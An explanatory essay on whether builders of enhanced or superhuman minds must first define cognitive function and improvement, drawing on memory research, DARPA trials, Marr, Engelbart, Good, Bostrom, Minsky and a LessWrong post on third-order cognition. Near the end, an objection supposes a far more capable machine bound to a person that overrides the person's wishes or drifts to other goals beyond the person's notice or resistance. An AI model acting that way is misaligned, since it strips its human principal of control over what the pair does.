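# Defining Cognitive Function and Improvement Before Building Superhuman Minds

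## The question and the terms it depends on

Cognitive enhancement is the attempt to improve a person's mental functioning by schooling, drugs, brain implants, computers or any other means. Some of its advocates want to raise people's abilities far beyond the present human range, and others want to build a separate mind superior to ours. Critics reply that nobody can sensibly begin either project without saying what the functions of a mind are, what would count as improving them, and where the change should take place. A small example shows why this demand has some force and why it is easy to overstate.

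### Doubling a working memory

Suppose a company offers to double a person's working memory, loosely, what people use to hold a phone number in mind while they look for a pen. The offer leaves open which function the company means, why more of it would be better, and whether the change will happen in the buyer's brain, a notebook or a software assistant, even though it looks like an ordinary engineering target.

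In the Psychonomic Society's *#whatWM?* discussion in 2016, the psychologist Nelson Cowan listed nine definitions of working memory used by researchers. Under one, working memory has separate stores for speech sounds and for visual and spatial material, with further processes to coordinate the two. Under another, it is the very few goals a person keeps active at once. A third includes long-term memory that a practised person has organised for easy retrieval. A company could in principle double any one of these without changing the others. The starting figure is also uncertain. For short-term memory, the simpler notion of holding items for a brief time, *About the Distinction between Working Memory and Short-Term Memory* gives two estimates, about seven chunks and about four.

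Klaus Oberauer, another psychologist in the discussion, replied that researchers agree well enough on which procedures measure working memory, even if they define it differently. Cowan accepted this but said that the procedures measure different aspects and do not always agree with one another, so there may be no common core. Still, Lewandowsky, in *#whatWM?*, put the literature on working memory at 54,000 publications, so a field can evidently do a great deal of work without agreeing on what its central term means.

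More is not always better, either. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, warn that a memory drug that works as intended could leave the user with more trivial "junk" memories. They had long-term memory in mind, but a working memory that held twice as much of whatever passed through it might also be a nuisance. "More" can also mean either more items or richer ones. The online proposal *working memory expansion* would use a brain-computer interface (a device that reads signals from the brain and writes others back) to hold an arbitrary number of items, but not to make each item arbitrarily elaborate. It also concedes that the added store would be "more like RAM than cache", because the user would have to query it, with some overhead, whereas the native contents of working memory are immediately available.

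A US military programme shows how much depends on where the change is made. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set contractors the goal of a 500% improvement in working memory, and Morrison, Kobus and Brown (2006) reported the results in *DARPA Improving Warfighter Information Intake Under Stress*. A Lockheed Martin team had fifteen volunteers use a simulated console for redirecting Tomahawk missiles while sensors tracked their brain activity and pupil size. When the readings suggested overload, software held back minor alerts and sent urgent ones through whichever channel, visual or verbal, was less busy. Successful retargeting rose by 642%. DaimlerChrysler, working with five drivers on public roads, took working memory to mean verbal processing and mental arithmetic, and reported a gain of 103%. Honeywell, using simulated infantry tasks, took it to mean capacity while multitasking,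 and reported a gain of 155%.

Those three figures can't be ranked because each team measured something different. More importantly, the software rearranged the volunteers' work without changing their brains. DARPA got its 500% if one counts the operator and the software together, but the experiment gives no reason to think the operator's own abilities grew. Morrison and colleagues also note that soldiers who used Honeywell's aids continuously would lose some situational awareness.

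### Function, ability and performance

Much of the confusion in the DARPA figures comes from using distinct terms as if they meant the same thing. Cognition means the processes by which a system takes in, selects, stores and uses information to guide what it does. Bostrom and Sandberg's definition is similar but refers to an organism, whereas "system" can also include a machine, or a person together with a notebook. A cognitive function is what one of those processes does or is for, such as storing information or inhibiting a response. Philosophers disagree about whether what a process does and what it is for are the same thing. An ability is what a system can do across a range of tasks. Psychologists can't observe an ability directly, so they infer it from performance, which is a measured result on a particular task under particular conditions.

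The three can change separately, as one man's training shows. *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) describes a subject, SF, who listened to random digits read at one per second and repeated them in order. Like most people, he could repeat about seven at first. After about 200 hours of practice over 18 months, he could repeat about 70. SF, a good long-distance runner, had taught himself to hear digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He then organized the times into a hierarchy of groups, fixed in advance, which he used to recall them.

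SF's digit recall had risen tenfold, but Chase and Ericsson concluded that the capacity of his short-term memory, which most people would have said he was training, had not changed at all. They thought he was using long-term memory to recall the extra digits. When they switched him from digits to letters three months into the practice, he fell back to about six consonants. Even with digits, the string he held by rehearsal alone almost never grew beyond six.

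One man's results are weak evidence, but larger studies point the same way. Norris, Hall and Gathercole (2019), in *Can short-term memory be trained?*, divided 80 adults into four groups, one of which practised recalling digits from a screen over 20 sessions. That group got better at recalling digits from a screen, but not at recalling spoken digits or letters on a screen, though both tasks are very similar to the trained one. With 20 people in a group, the study could easily have missed a modest gain, and in another group training did carry over, from spotting changes of colour to spotting changes in the angle of lines. So training can transfer to other tasks, but we cannot infer that it has from improvement on the trained task.

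*Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises a meta-analysis of 87 studies of working-memory training that shows the same gradient. Compared with people who did some other activity, trainees gained about 0.8 of a standard deviation on tasks like the ones they had practised, about 0.3 on other measures of working memory, and less than 0.1 on tests of reasoning, reading and arithmetic. A company could therefore keep a promise to "double working memory" on the practised tasks while barely improving reasoning, reading or arithmetic. A sponsor who looked only at the size of the gain would also choose mnemonic tricks over drugs. According to Bostrom (2008), in *Smart Policy*, mnemonic tricks can improve performance on a narrow task by 1,000% or more, while drugs typically add 10 to 20% on a test but may do so on every task that relies on the same kind of memory.

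### A definition and what it leaves open

In the field's standard definition, Bostrom and Sandberg describe cognitive enhancement as amplifying or extending "core capacities of the mind" by improving or augmenting "internal or external information processing systems". This definition suits their purpose, which was to survey everything from caffeine to gene therapy and ask how governments should regulate it. It is less helpful for deciding whether a builder must define cognitive function and improvement first, because each of its main terms is in dispute.

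Bostrom and Sandberg list the "core capacities" as perception, attention, understanding, memory, and the reasoning and motor coordination that guide behaviour, and they distinguish these from narrow skills and specialised knowledge. One of their own examples is hard to square with that distinction. They count the method of loci, in which a person memorises items by placing them along an imagined walk through a building, as a classic form of enhancement, but they also report that such techniques do not seem to help in complex everyday activities, which makes the method sound like a narrow skill. The definition depends heavily on the word "core", and a list of faculties does not explain why those faculties qualify. *Hacking the Brain* (2019) adds that no known intervention augments brain function in general; each targets a particular domain, so someone always has to specify which one.

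The definition uses the word "improvement" without giving a standard for it. Bostrom and Sandberg exclude interventions that repair a specific disease or defect, which they class as therapy. That exclusion depends on a person's condition before the intervention and doesn't settle which changes count as improvements. Some rival definitions include a standard. *Neuroenhancement* (Erler and Forlini, 2020) mentions a "welfarist" definition, on which an enhancement is whatever raises a person's chance of a good life.

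The phrase "internal or external" allows an enhancement to be located anywhere, so pen and paper, calculators, search engines and implants all count. The DARPA software was clearly an enhancement under this definition, even though its user may have been just as forgetful afterwards.

The definition does make clear that an enhanced person need not be superhuman. Bostrom and Sandberg imagine someone with a naturally poor memory who takes an enhancer and still remembers less than someone with early-stage Alzheimer's disease. "Superhuman" means exceeding human performance, which is vague unless one specifies the task and the humans used for comparison. As of late 2026, AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and they often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. They already outperform nearly everyone on such tasks,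 but they still trail human experts on some others.

### Marr's cash register

The classic case for why a builder needs to know what a function is comes from the vision scientist David Marr. Marr (1982) argued that understanding any machine that processes information requires answering questions at three levels, which he explained with a supermarket cash register.

The top level is what the register computes and why. It adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, splitting them into two piles should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr pointed out that addition is the only operation that meets all these conditions. The middle level is the procedure and the way the machine represents numbers. Most registers use decimal digits and carry from right to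 left, but binary would also work. The bottom level is the physical form, which may be gears or transistors. A child doing sums on paper can follow the same procedure as the register without sharing any of its hardware.

The levels help with enhancement because "better" means something different at each one. A faster chip improves the register's hardware. A procedure that tolerates small errors in its inputs improves the middle level. A register that multiplied the prices would be worse however fast it ran, but we can say so only because the top level specifies what the machine is for. The same distinctions apply to SF. He changed the representation, from digits to running times, and the procedure for recovering the digits. On Chase and Ericsson's reading, his underlying capacity did not change.

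Marr's theory grew out of a practical complaint. Early researchers in computer vision would invent a trick for finding the edges of objects in a picture, run it on some images and see what came out. Marr granted that this produced interesting ideas. But few people compared the tricks, and nobody could try to prove which was best, because nobody had said precisely what an edge detector should do. This is probably the clearest example of work stalling for lack of a definition. The missing definition only blocked a proof that one detector was the best possible, though. Comparing two detectors on a set of pictures required much less, and Marr mentions one pair of researchers who tried.

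A good account of the top level also leaves open most of how to build the system. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of choosing the option with the highest expected value. A system could calculate and compare every value, follow a rule of thumb, or imagine a few outcomes and average them, and any of these methods could run on neurons or silicon. Some philosophers object to separating the levels so strictly, because the parts of a real brain and their purposes have to be worked out together. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) defend the separation in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, arguing that the top level concerns the surroundings that determine which computations a mechanism needs to perform.

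Bostrom and Sandberg expect that, as people store more outside their heads, they will need memory less for holding raw data and more for linking it into usable concepts. If they are right, the company selling memory could be improving its customers' raw storage when they have less need for it.

### Three strengths of the demand

"You must define it first" can mean at least three things, and people who say it often slide from one to another.

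The most ambitious version of the argument for defining terms first holds that without a definition, there is no fact about improvement. If "working memory" has nine meanings and a company says it doubled working memory without picking one, its claim is neither true nor false. The argument is persuasive about that claim, but less persuasive about whether anything improved, since people could make dirty water cleaner long before anyone knew that water was H2O.

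A weaker version of the claim is that there may be a fact about whether a mind has improved, but nobody could tell without a definition. Marr's edge detectors lend this some support. But a rough proxy may be enough. TsviBT, in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, calls IQ "a very imperfect but measurable and sufficient proxy" for the ability to solve problems, and proposes to work from that. This approach depends on the proxy being sufficient, and the 87 training studies show that a score can rise a lot while the ability it stands for hardly changes.

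The claim that nobody could build a superhuman mind without a definition is perhaps the weakest of the three, though it sounds the most hard-headed. TsviBT concedes that we cannot extract from human genetics the knowledge needed to engineer a capable brain from scratch, but argues that we can extract scores for genomes, and that selecting on those scores would be enough. SF is a smaller example that has already happened. He built a remarkable memory skill with no theory of memory to guide him, but after every list he found out whether he had got it right. That feedback is part of a specification, a statement made beforehand of what a system must do and how to judge success, and one can have a specification without knowing what the underlying function is.

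Each of these claims could be true or false regardless of the others. A working device would refute the third claim, but only for someone who could already tell that it worked, and if the second claim is true, no one could. A person may reject all three and still think it prudent to define terms early, because doing so saves money or prevents harm.

Some people hold that builders of superhuman minds should define the cognitive functions and the standard of improvement before they start. Others would build and test first, then base the definitions on what works. A third group thinks that one general measure of intelligence makes a long list of functions unnecessary. A fourth rejects the aim itself, arguing that "a mind better than ours" is too ill-defined to be a goal.

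## Proposals for enhanced minds and for a level above the human mind

People have been making detailed proposals for better minds for at least sixty years, and some specify far more than others. Builders need to specify different things before starting, depending on whether they want to enhance people, build a superior machine or add a new layer on top of the human mind.

### Engelbart's person with tools

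*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), one of the earliest detailed proposals, set out a programme for the US Air Force to help diplomats, scientists, lawyers and designers with complex problems without altering their brains. Engelbart defined "augmenting" as helping a person to understand a complex situation faster or better, find faster or better solutions, or cope with problems that had previously defeated them. He excluded isolated clever tricks. In his best-known illustration, an architect works at a large screen with a computer "clerk", which redraws the hillside as he plans its excavation and calculates that glare from one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6.30 on midsummer mornings.

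Engelbart studied a person together with artefacts, language, methods and training. Artefacts are physical objects, from pencils to computers. Language includes the concepts a person uses to divide up the world and the symbols for those concepts. Methods are ways of organising work, and training gives the person enough skill with the other three for them to be useful. He called this system H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artefacts and methodology in which he is trained.

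Abilities in this system form a hierarchy. Writing a memo takes planning, composing, copying and distributing, and an "executive" capability that calls on each at the right moment. A small change low in the hierarchy can therefore change much of what is above it. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a pen-like scanner that would retype any passage the writer swept it across. A writer who could copy this easily could write down thoughts in any order, build new drafts from pieces of old ones and keep more elaborate files, and those habits would make further methods worth trying.

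Engelbart was unusually clear about location. He looked for the source of a computer's intelligence by going down from program statements to machine commands, circuits and transistors, and at no level could he point to the intelligent part. Intelligence was "elusively distributed" through the hierarchy, and he thought the same was true of people. He therefore made no attempt to raise anyone's native intelligence. The amplified intelligence would belong to the person and tools together, much as the DARPA contractors' gains belonged to the operator and the software. (Philosophers still argue over whether tools can literally be part of a mind.)

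He was vaguer about improvement. He described increased capability as a "mixture" of faster and better comprehension and faster and better solutions. He didn't say how much weight each should get, so a tool that made people think faster but less deeply would be hard to score.

Engelbart argued partly for and partly against defining first. He insisted that nobody could sensibly design a research programme without a conceptual framework that identified the important parts of the system and the changes likely to improve it. But he also thought that no existing theory could evaluate the system as a whole, so progress would require experiments. He planned to pursue the quickest gains first, starting with tools for computer programmers, and to use them in pursuing the next ones. Combining a framework with experiments seems reasonable, because the framework helps a builder decide where to look,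 but only experiments can settle whether anything got better.

### Seven standard deviations above the mean

Engelbart doubted that native intelligence was what held people back, but TsviBT thinks it is, at least for the hardest problems. The 2024 overview proposes creating many people whose cognitive capabilities are seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. TsviBT believes such people are needed to solve the philosophical problems that prevent the safe creation of highly capable AI, and that nobody alive can solve these problems in the time available.

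The figure is precise but hard to interpret. Roughly a hundred billion people have ever lived, so probably none reached this level, and no test-maker has had such people to calibrate a test on. TsviBT also lists the virtues to be increased: philosophical problem-solving, creativity, wisdom, taste, memory, speed, cleverness, understanding and judgement. Someone could have an astonishing memory but ordinary wisdom. The overview gives no rule for combining the nine virtues, and in practice IQ is used as a proxy for all of them.

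TsviBT sorts the routes by where the necessary knowledge comes from. A builder can "copy nature's work" by finding out what distinguishes the most able existing brains, or try to work out from scratch how a brain might think better. The favoured route, germline engineering, copies nature. It means making a baby from a cell whose genome contains many variants associated with high IQ. TsviBT calculates that very strong selection would add more than 50 IQ points, or about 3.3 standard deviations, which is less than half the target of seven. Reaching the target would presumably take better genetic scores, still stronger selection or parents who were already exceptional. Editing genes in adults' brain cells would achieve less, perhaps two or three standard deviations on an optimistic view, because many of the relevant genes are no longer active and many cells would never receive the edits.

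Other proposals would add hardware to the brain. Long-range wiring takes up about half of the human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests to TsviBT that fast communication between distant areas matters a lot for thinking. A surgeon might therefore implant electrodes in several areas of one brain and connect them to each other. As of 2024, implants provided fewer than 10,000 connections, and a major effect would probably need more than a million. The electrodes also killed more neurons than they recorded. Linking two people's brains might be worthwhile with far fewer connections. TsviBT also considers connecting a brain to neurons grown in a dish, transplanting a hundred million or more new neurons, finding signalling molecules that restore childhood learning in adults, and emulating a scanned brain on a computer.

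These methods all change or replace the brain, and TsviBT thinks little of methods that do neither. The overview covers search engines, text editors, mathematical proof and the culture of productive research groups, which roughly match Engelbart's artefacts, methods and training. But TsviBT dismisses mnemonic systems and software aids as "weaksauce", because nobody can see or understand human thinking well enough to share, debug or improve it the way programmers improve code. TsviBT takes this ignorance as a reason to copy nature, which has already made some brains that work very well, whereas a critic who wants definitions first would take it as a reason to wait.

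### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician Irving John Good wanted to build a machine instead. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could presumably design better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the argument with explicit premises.

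Good's definition covers every intellectual activity without listing any, and it sets the best human at each as the standard. But a machine that surpassed people only at designing machines would be enough to set off the intelligence explosion, even if it wrote poetry badly. A builder who wanted an explosion would therefore have to specify only that ability, but would still have to define "a better machine." Good presumably meant a machine that is better at designing machines, but he didn't say so.

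Good's initial view of how much a builder must understand was close to that of people who want definitions first. He wrote that to design an ultraintelligent machine we need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and he devoted much of the paper to a theory of how groups of neurons store memories and meanings. He also proposed a purpose for meaning. People often remember for years what a passage meant but seldom how it was worded, and Good argued that this saves storage and effort in handling information. That argument belongs to Marr's top level, which concerns what a process does and why.

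He then conceded that a detailed knowledge of semantics might be unnecessary, because an artificial neural network with well-chosen parameters would learn from experience, through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. Its teacher would need to know roughly as much semantics as a child's teacher does. The builders would arrive at the parameters, and even at the design philosophy, by successive approximation. He seems to have guessed well, since today's language models learned to handle meaning without anyone first supplying a full theory of it.

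Good also distinguished surpassing people from benefiting them. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", though he was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative.

### Faster, more numerous or better

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three ways a machine could surpass people. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

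Making a mind faster requires hardly any definition of its cognitive functions, because they can all stay as they are. If engineers could run a copy of a human mind ten thousand times faster, they could measure the improvement with a clock. They would still need to check that the faster mind did the same things as the slower one, but they could do that without a theory of its cognitive functions.

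A collective needs someone to divide the work and combine the answers. Bostrom noted that collectives do best on problems that can be split into parts that people can solve in parallel and check independently. The improvement comes from the organisation, as it does for Engelbart, and the members may be no cleverer than before.

Quality is the difficult case. Bostrom explained it by comparing typical human minds with minds that lack some of their abilities. Other animals lack complex language and elaborate long-term planning, and some people with brain damage lose one specific ability while keeping the rest. There may be further abilities that no human has, and a mind that had them might find easy what we find impossible. This is plausible, and it identifies the improvement as new functions rather than more speed or more members. But a builder learns from it only that human minds may lack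 some abilities. Bostrom thought the choice between the three might matter less in the long run, since any of them could eventually develop the technology to create the others.

### A brain that watches a brain

Writers who propose a level above human cognition usually identify the missing ability as metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the simplest version in *B-Brains*, a single page of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. He divided a brain into two parts. The A-brain senses and acts on the outside world. The B-brain's inputs and outputs connect only to the A-brain.

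Minsky listed ways B could help A. If A keeps repeating itself, B makes it stop and try something else. If A is lost in detail, B pushes it towards a broader view, and if A is too vague, towards a more specific one. B can do this without knowing what A's activity means. Minsky compared B to a management consultant, who doesn't need to understand a client's profession to tell that the client keeps repeating the same steps.

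He also saw how it could go wrong. Suppose A is adding up a long column of numbers. To B this looks like a repetitive loop, so it interferes, and the person complains of being bored. The problem is more serious than Minsky's light tone suggests, because repetition is easy to detect from inside the system, but whether it is useful depends on A's goal, which B may have no information about. Minsky's list also has B making A remember whatever B "considers good", but he doesn't explain how B determines what is good. He specified what the upper level does and where it sits, but not what makes its interventions improvements.

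Minsky was describing how an ordinary mind, not a superhuman one, might keep track of itself. He remarked that there was no reason to stop at two levels, since a C-brain could watch the B-brain, and so on.

Elon Musk has used a similar picture to explain Neuralink, his brain-implant company. In interviews around the time the company launched, he described the limbic system, roughly the brain's machinery for emotion and drives, as one layer and the cortex, which reasons and plans, as a second, with a digital "tertiary layer" above both. He said people already have this third layer in their phones and computers, but the connection is slow because they have to use their fingers to enter information, and an implant would speed it up.

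On this account, the improvement is greater bandwidth, which helps only if the layers have something useful to send each other. TsviBT doubts that they do, because programmers don't know how to write code that transforms signals in ways a brain could use. Unlike Minsky's B-brain, Musk's third layer need not monitor or direct the other two. It could be "above" the cortex only in that it comes later and appears higher in the diagram.

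### Wisdom as a second level

Recent AI research describes the upper level's function more specifically. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) starts from human wisdom, which it treats as a set of strategies for problems that can't be solved by calculation. For example, the values at stake may have no common scale, or the possible outcomes may be impossible to list. People tackle such problems with rules of thumb, stories about what might happen and sometimes formal procedures. These "object-level" strategies often conflict, as proverbs do. A second, metacognitive level has to find the information each strategy needs, choose between conflicting strategies, and check the result for absurdity.

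Their example is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist. She notices that she does not understand a patient's symptoms, consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, considers whether his knowledge fits this case, and adopts his view. An observer can see whether someone does these things. Johnson and colleagues also suggest how engineers might build equivalents into a machine. A checkpoint could pause a model whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, a separate "auditor" module could criticise its reasoning, or several models could cross-examine one another before any of them answered.

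The definition has become more precise. In a 2025 draft, Johnson and colleagues argued that AI systems particularly struggle with metacognition. In the version published in 2026, they credited language models with several rudimentary forms of it, such as judging whether a step in an easier maths problem had led in the right direction. Their main criticism was now limited to "perspectival" metacognition, the coordination of different and perhaps incompatible points of view. The work needed an initial definition, but a better one came after researchers had machines to test it on.

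Measuring wisdom is harder. Most existing tests of metacognition check whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy, which is well defined but narrow. A test of wisdom has to assess the reasoning as well as the answer, because a model could reproduce a wise person's decisions without being wise. Johnson and colleagues propose adapting social dilemmas psychologists already use with people and having the reasoning scored by human raters, or by other models whose scores agree with theirs.

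That could work up to the human level. Beyond it, raters might mark down a machine for reasoning better than they do, or just differently. Much of human metacognition exists to conserve scarce mental effort, so a machine with more computing power might rationally deliberate for much longer. Johnson and colleagues list as open questions whether AI wisdom could exceed human wisdom and how humans would know if it did.

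### Third-order cognition

*Third-order cognition as a model of superintelligence* (2025), a post on the online forum LessWrong, tries to define a mind that is above ours in kind by sorting cognition into orders. First-order cognition consists of perception, learned association and the selection of actions, and the post attributes it to reptiles, most fish and most insects. Second-order cognition adds robust metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, which humans have and great apes, crows and dolphins may have too. The post argues that a superintelligence would greatly exceed humans in virtually every domain, including metacognition, and would therefore handle metacognition in ways beyond our understanding. It calls this third-order cognition. The conclusion doesn't follow, since a machine can exceed people at a task without baffling them, as a pocket calculator does with long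 division.

The definition has three conditions. The first, identity coupling, requires the higher system to identify with a distinct second-order being or subsystem, which reciprocates through shared context. Coupling ranges from weak in a model trained on human writing to strong in a model that takes in a single person's data minute by minute.

The second condition, lower-order irreconcilability, is all or nothing. Human-level cognition must be unable to make coherent sense of what the higher level is doing, even with more memory or computing power. It may still pick up signals from the higher level, as a flat surface catches the shadow of a sphere. The third condition, two-way integration, requires the levels to send signals to each other, at a bandwidth that can range from that of typed questions to that of a direct link to the nervous system.

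The definition of a level above the human mind depends mainly on irreconcilability, for which the author proposes a test. The higher level should predict what happens at the lower level more accurately than the lower level can, by a statistically significant margin, for example by predicting an individual human thought before it happens. The author would fix the thresholds in advance and compare the predictions with those of the best second-order predictors. Passing would be enough to show irreconcilability, but a system could be irreconcilable without passing. Human bafflement is necessary but not sufficient, since otherwise everything we fail to understand would count as irreconcilable.

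The author next asks what would qualify, and distinguishes a unified individual (a "substance being") from a looser coalition (an "aggregate being"). A combination must meet five further conditions, modelled on a typical human, to count as a unified individual. These include having a single standpoint on what it wants and having parts that all serve the survival of the same being.

| Combination | Author's verdict | Main reason |
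|---|---|---|
| A person bound to a superintelligence | Likely passes as a unified individual | A strong enough implant and shared goals could join the two |
| Humanity and the economy | Fails | The economy is too impersonal for identity coupling |
| A person and a corporation | May pass, but only as a coalition | The person and the firm can legitimately want different things |
| A chimpanzee and a computer | Likely fails | Identity coupling is doubtful |
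| A chimpanzee and a human researcher | May pass, but only as a coalition | They resemble each other and exchange signals, but the human brain is larger and more specialised |
| A superintelligence with no tie to people | Likely passes as a unified individual | It can identify with its own less capable parts |

Some of these verdicts fit together badly. The economy fails for lack of identity coupling, but in a footnote the author cites it as a case of third-order cognition that makes no explicit predictions. The unattached superintelligence meets the identity condition by identifying with its own subsystems, so almost any complicated mind could easily meet it. The author places great apes and humans in the same second-order tier, but counts the human as possibly irreconcilable for the chimpanzee. If one second-order thinker can be irreconcilable for another, irreconcilability does not mark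 the boundary between the second order and the third.

### Objections from the comments

One commenter on *Third-order cognition as a model of superintelligence* objected that people can already think about their thinking about their thinking, but seldom find it useful. *Levels of Mental Activities* (Minsky, 2005) supports the first claim. It divides human thought into six levels and illustrates them with the story of Joan, who is late for a meeting and sprints across a road in front of a car. She turns her head at a sound by instinct, has learned that cars are dangerous, and deliberates about what to say at the meeting. At the other three levels, she thinks about herself. She reflects on her decision to run, keeps track of the plans she has made, and compares her conduct with her ideals by wondering what her friends would have thought of her.

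The author replied that all such thinking, up to the most abstract mathematics, is metacognition in different degrees, because a human mind can make sense of it. Third-order cognition is by definition what metacognition cannot make sense of. This answers the objection, but it also means that a mind cannot reach the third order by adding levels of self-monitoring, so "third" no longer refers to a number of levels.

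Another commenter liked the scheme and concluded that superintelligences already exist. Governments and corporations work hard to organise and motivate the thinking people inside them, which looks like metacognition about metacognition. The author agreed about corporations, dropping the original "maybe", and repeated only that a corporation is not a unified individual. If so, third-order cognition is centuries old and arose without anyone defining it, which counts against the claim that nobody could build a higher mind without a definition. It also makes the category much less impressive. The author would exclude a lemonade stand, which a person can understand, and include Microsoft, which supposedly nobody can. But the two seem to differ mostly in size. No one could hold all of Microsoft in mind at once, although its employees can presumably explain their own parts of it.

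The first commenter also doubted that prediction requires much intelligence. Given enough data, a system might approximate what a person will do without understanding the person's reasons, much as an animal can learn how to behave without knowing why. The author came closest to answering this earlier in the exchange, by saying that the predictions would rest on both huge amounts of context and ways of integrating it that are beyond our comprehension. But the proposed test cannot show whether a system integrates context in such ways, because a system relying on data alone could predict just as accurately.

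Fairly ordinary software has already passed a weak version of the test. In 2008 the neuroscientist Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict which of two buttons volunteers would press, several seconds before the volunteers were aware of having decided. The predictions were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but the volunteers could hardly have done as well at that point. The software was a standard pattern classifier that its users fully understood, yet it would count as beyond human understanding if passing the test is sufficient for irreconcilability, as the author holds.

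The author had no answer to one further objection, which OpenAI's model o3 generated from a draft. If the machine is vastly more capable than the person bound to it, the person becomes the junior partner. The machine might override the person's wishes for their own good, and if it drifted towards other goals, the person might not notice or be able to resist. The author had suggested that control would merely move between layers of one self, as it does between conscious and unconscious thought. But an intervention can make the pair more capable while giving the human half less say over what the pair does, so calling it a success requires first deciding whose improvement counts.

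### Whether "beyond our understanding" names a function

The phrase "beyond our understanding" describes a relation between a process and whoever is trying to understand it, so a builder cannot learn from it what the process does or is for. That relation can change while the process stays the same. If researchers worked out how a supposedly third-order system thinks, the system would drop to the second order even though it still did exactly what it did before.

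*Third-order cognition as a model of superintelligence* has a partial defence, which is that its condition depends on whether a human-level mind could make sense of the process in theory, given enough information and attention. Present ignorance would then not be enough to meet the condition. But this version is very hard to meet. A patient person with unlimited time and paper could carry out every step of any computer program by hand. If following the steps counts as understanding, people can understand every program. If it does not, the condition depends on an account of what understanding is, which the paper does not give. The economy probably fails the stricter version too, because one of the paper's main reasons for thinking it incomprehensible is that a complete model would need an intractable amount of data and computing power.

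In a footnote, the author concedes that the argument risks being circular and calls the "beyond our comprehension" clause a "sleight-of-hand", but considers it valid.

Elsewhere in the post, the third level has specific functions. It assesses the state, confidence and conflicts of the levels below, estimates its own uncertainty, decides when to defer, and makes the final evaluation of what the whole being will do. These functions are quite easy to understand, and they closely resemble the jobs that Minsky gave to the B-brain and that Johnson and colleagues give to wise metacognition. An engineer could start building them now, and the result would be a better-supervised second-order mind. The post names no function for the part of the proposal that is supposed to be incomprehensible.

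Such a function could still exist. The author imagines a room full of the smartest chimpanzees and doubts that they could understand how humans think of them, because they have no working model of written language. They could not have specified writing as a goal either. Yet writing serves a function, and it has improved what people can remember and work out. Bostrom's idea of quality superintelligence suggests that there may likewise be some ability that we cannot describe.

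Builders can't aim for an ability they can't conceive of, but they can specify results that humans are able to check, such as a proof, a working drug or an accurate forecast, and accept any process that produces them. A third-order mind and a very good second-order mind would fit that specification equally well, so the builders would have no reason to care which one they had built.

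## The case for defining functions and improvement first

People who want definitions first often ask, rhetorically, how anyone can improve a mind without knowing what a mind does. The argument behind this question has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Every improvement is an improvement of something, so a claim to have improved cognition is incomplete until it names a function.
2. Telling an improvement from a mere change takes a standard by which the result is better.
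3. A deliberate intervention has to act on whatever carries out the function.
4. Therefore, anyone who sets out to improve cognition must first specify the function, the standard and the location of the intervention.

Each premise is hard to deny, but together they don't show that the definitions must come first. An improvement may require a function, a standard and a location even if nobody has specified them beforehand. People drank coffee to stay alert for centuries before pharmacologists found that caffeine blocks the brain's receptors for adenosine, a substance that makes us sleepy. The drinkers knew which function they wanted to improve and had a rough standard, which was not nodding off, but they didn't know where the coffee acted. The argument therefore needs the further assumption that a builder who doesn't know these things in advance will fail. This is fairly plausible for the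 standard but much less so for the location.

The claim that there is no fact about improvement without a definition rests on the premises about functions and standards. Those premises show that "better" is incomplete until we can say what something is better at and by what measure, but not that anyone must already have said so.

The claim that we could not recognize an improvement without a definition rests mainly on the premise about standards, and it is the best reason for putting the definition first. Suppose a company tests a worthless product on twenty separate abilities, and each test has a 5% chance of showing a spurious gain. If the tests are independent, the company has a 64% chance of finding at least one gain. If it chooses its standard afterwards, it can then announce that this was the ability it meant to improve.

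The claim that nobody could build a better mind without a definition depends on the premise about location and the assumption that the builder has to know the location. Coffee is a counterexample to that assumption, because the bloodstream carries caffeine to the brain without the drinker deciding where it should act. This may not generalise to every intervention, since a surgeon implanting electrodes has to decide where to put them.

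### From a change in performance to an enhancement

Shook, Galvagni and Giordano (2014), in *Cognitive enhancement kept within contexts*, examine what makes a change an enhancement. They call an intervention that alters how someone performs a specified task a performance modifier. If the change is positive by some normative standard, the intervention is also a performance improver. If people regard the task as intellectual, they may loosely call the intervention an intellectual enhancement, without any reference to the brain.

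Suppose a proofreader takes a pill and starts catching more errors. The pill is a performance modifier if it caused the change. It is an improver if catching errors matters most, though an editor an hour from deadline might prefer a faster proofreader who missed a few. Proofreading is intellectual work, so the pill qualifies as an intellectual enhancement in the loose sense. But it may have worked just by relieving the proofreader's backache, without improving his reading or attention.

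To call the pill a cognitive enhancement, we would have to connect the performance to what the brain is doing and judge the result. Shook and colleagues think there are three competing standards for judging it. The first is the individual's own physiology. A researcher can compare a person's brain with its earlier state, which shows a change but not whether the change is good. The second is human normality, but deciding whose brain counts as normal is already a value judgement. The third is ethical, based on how well the person manages life as a whole.

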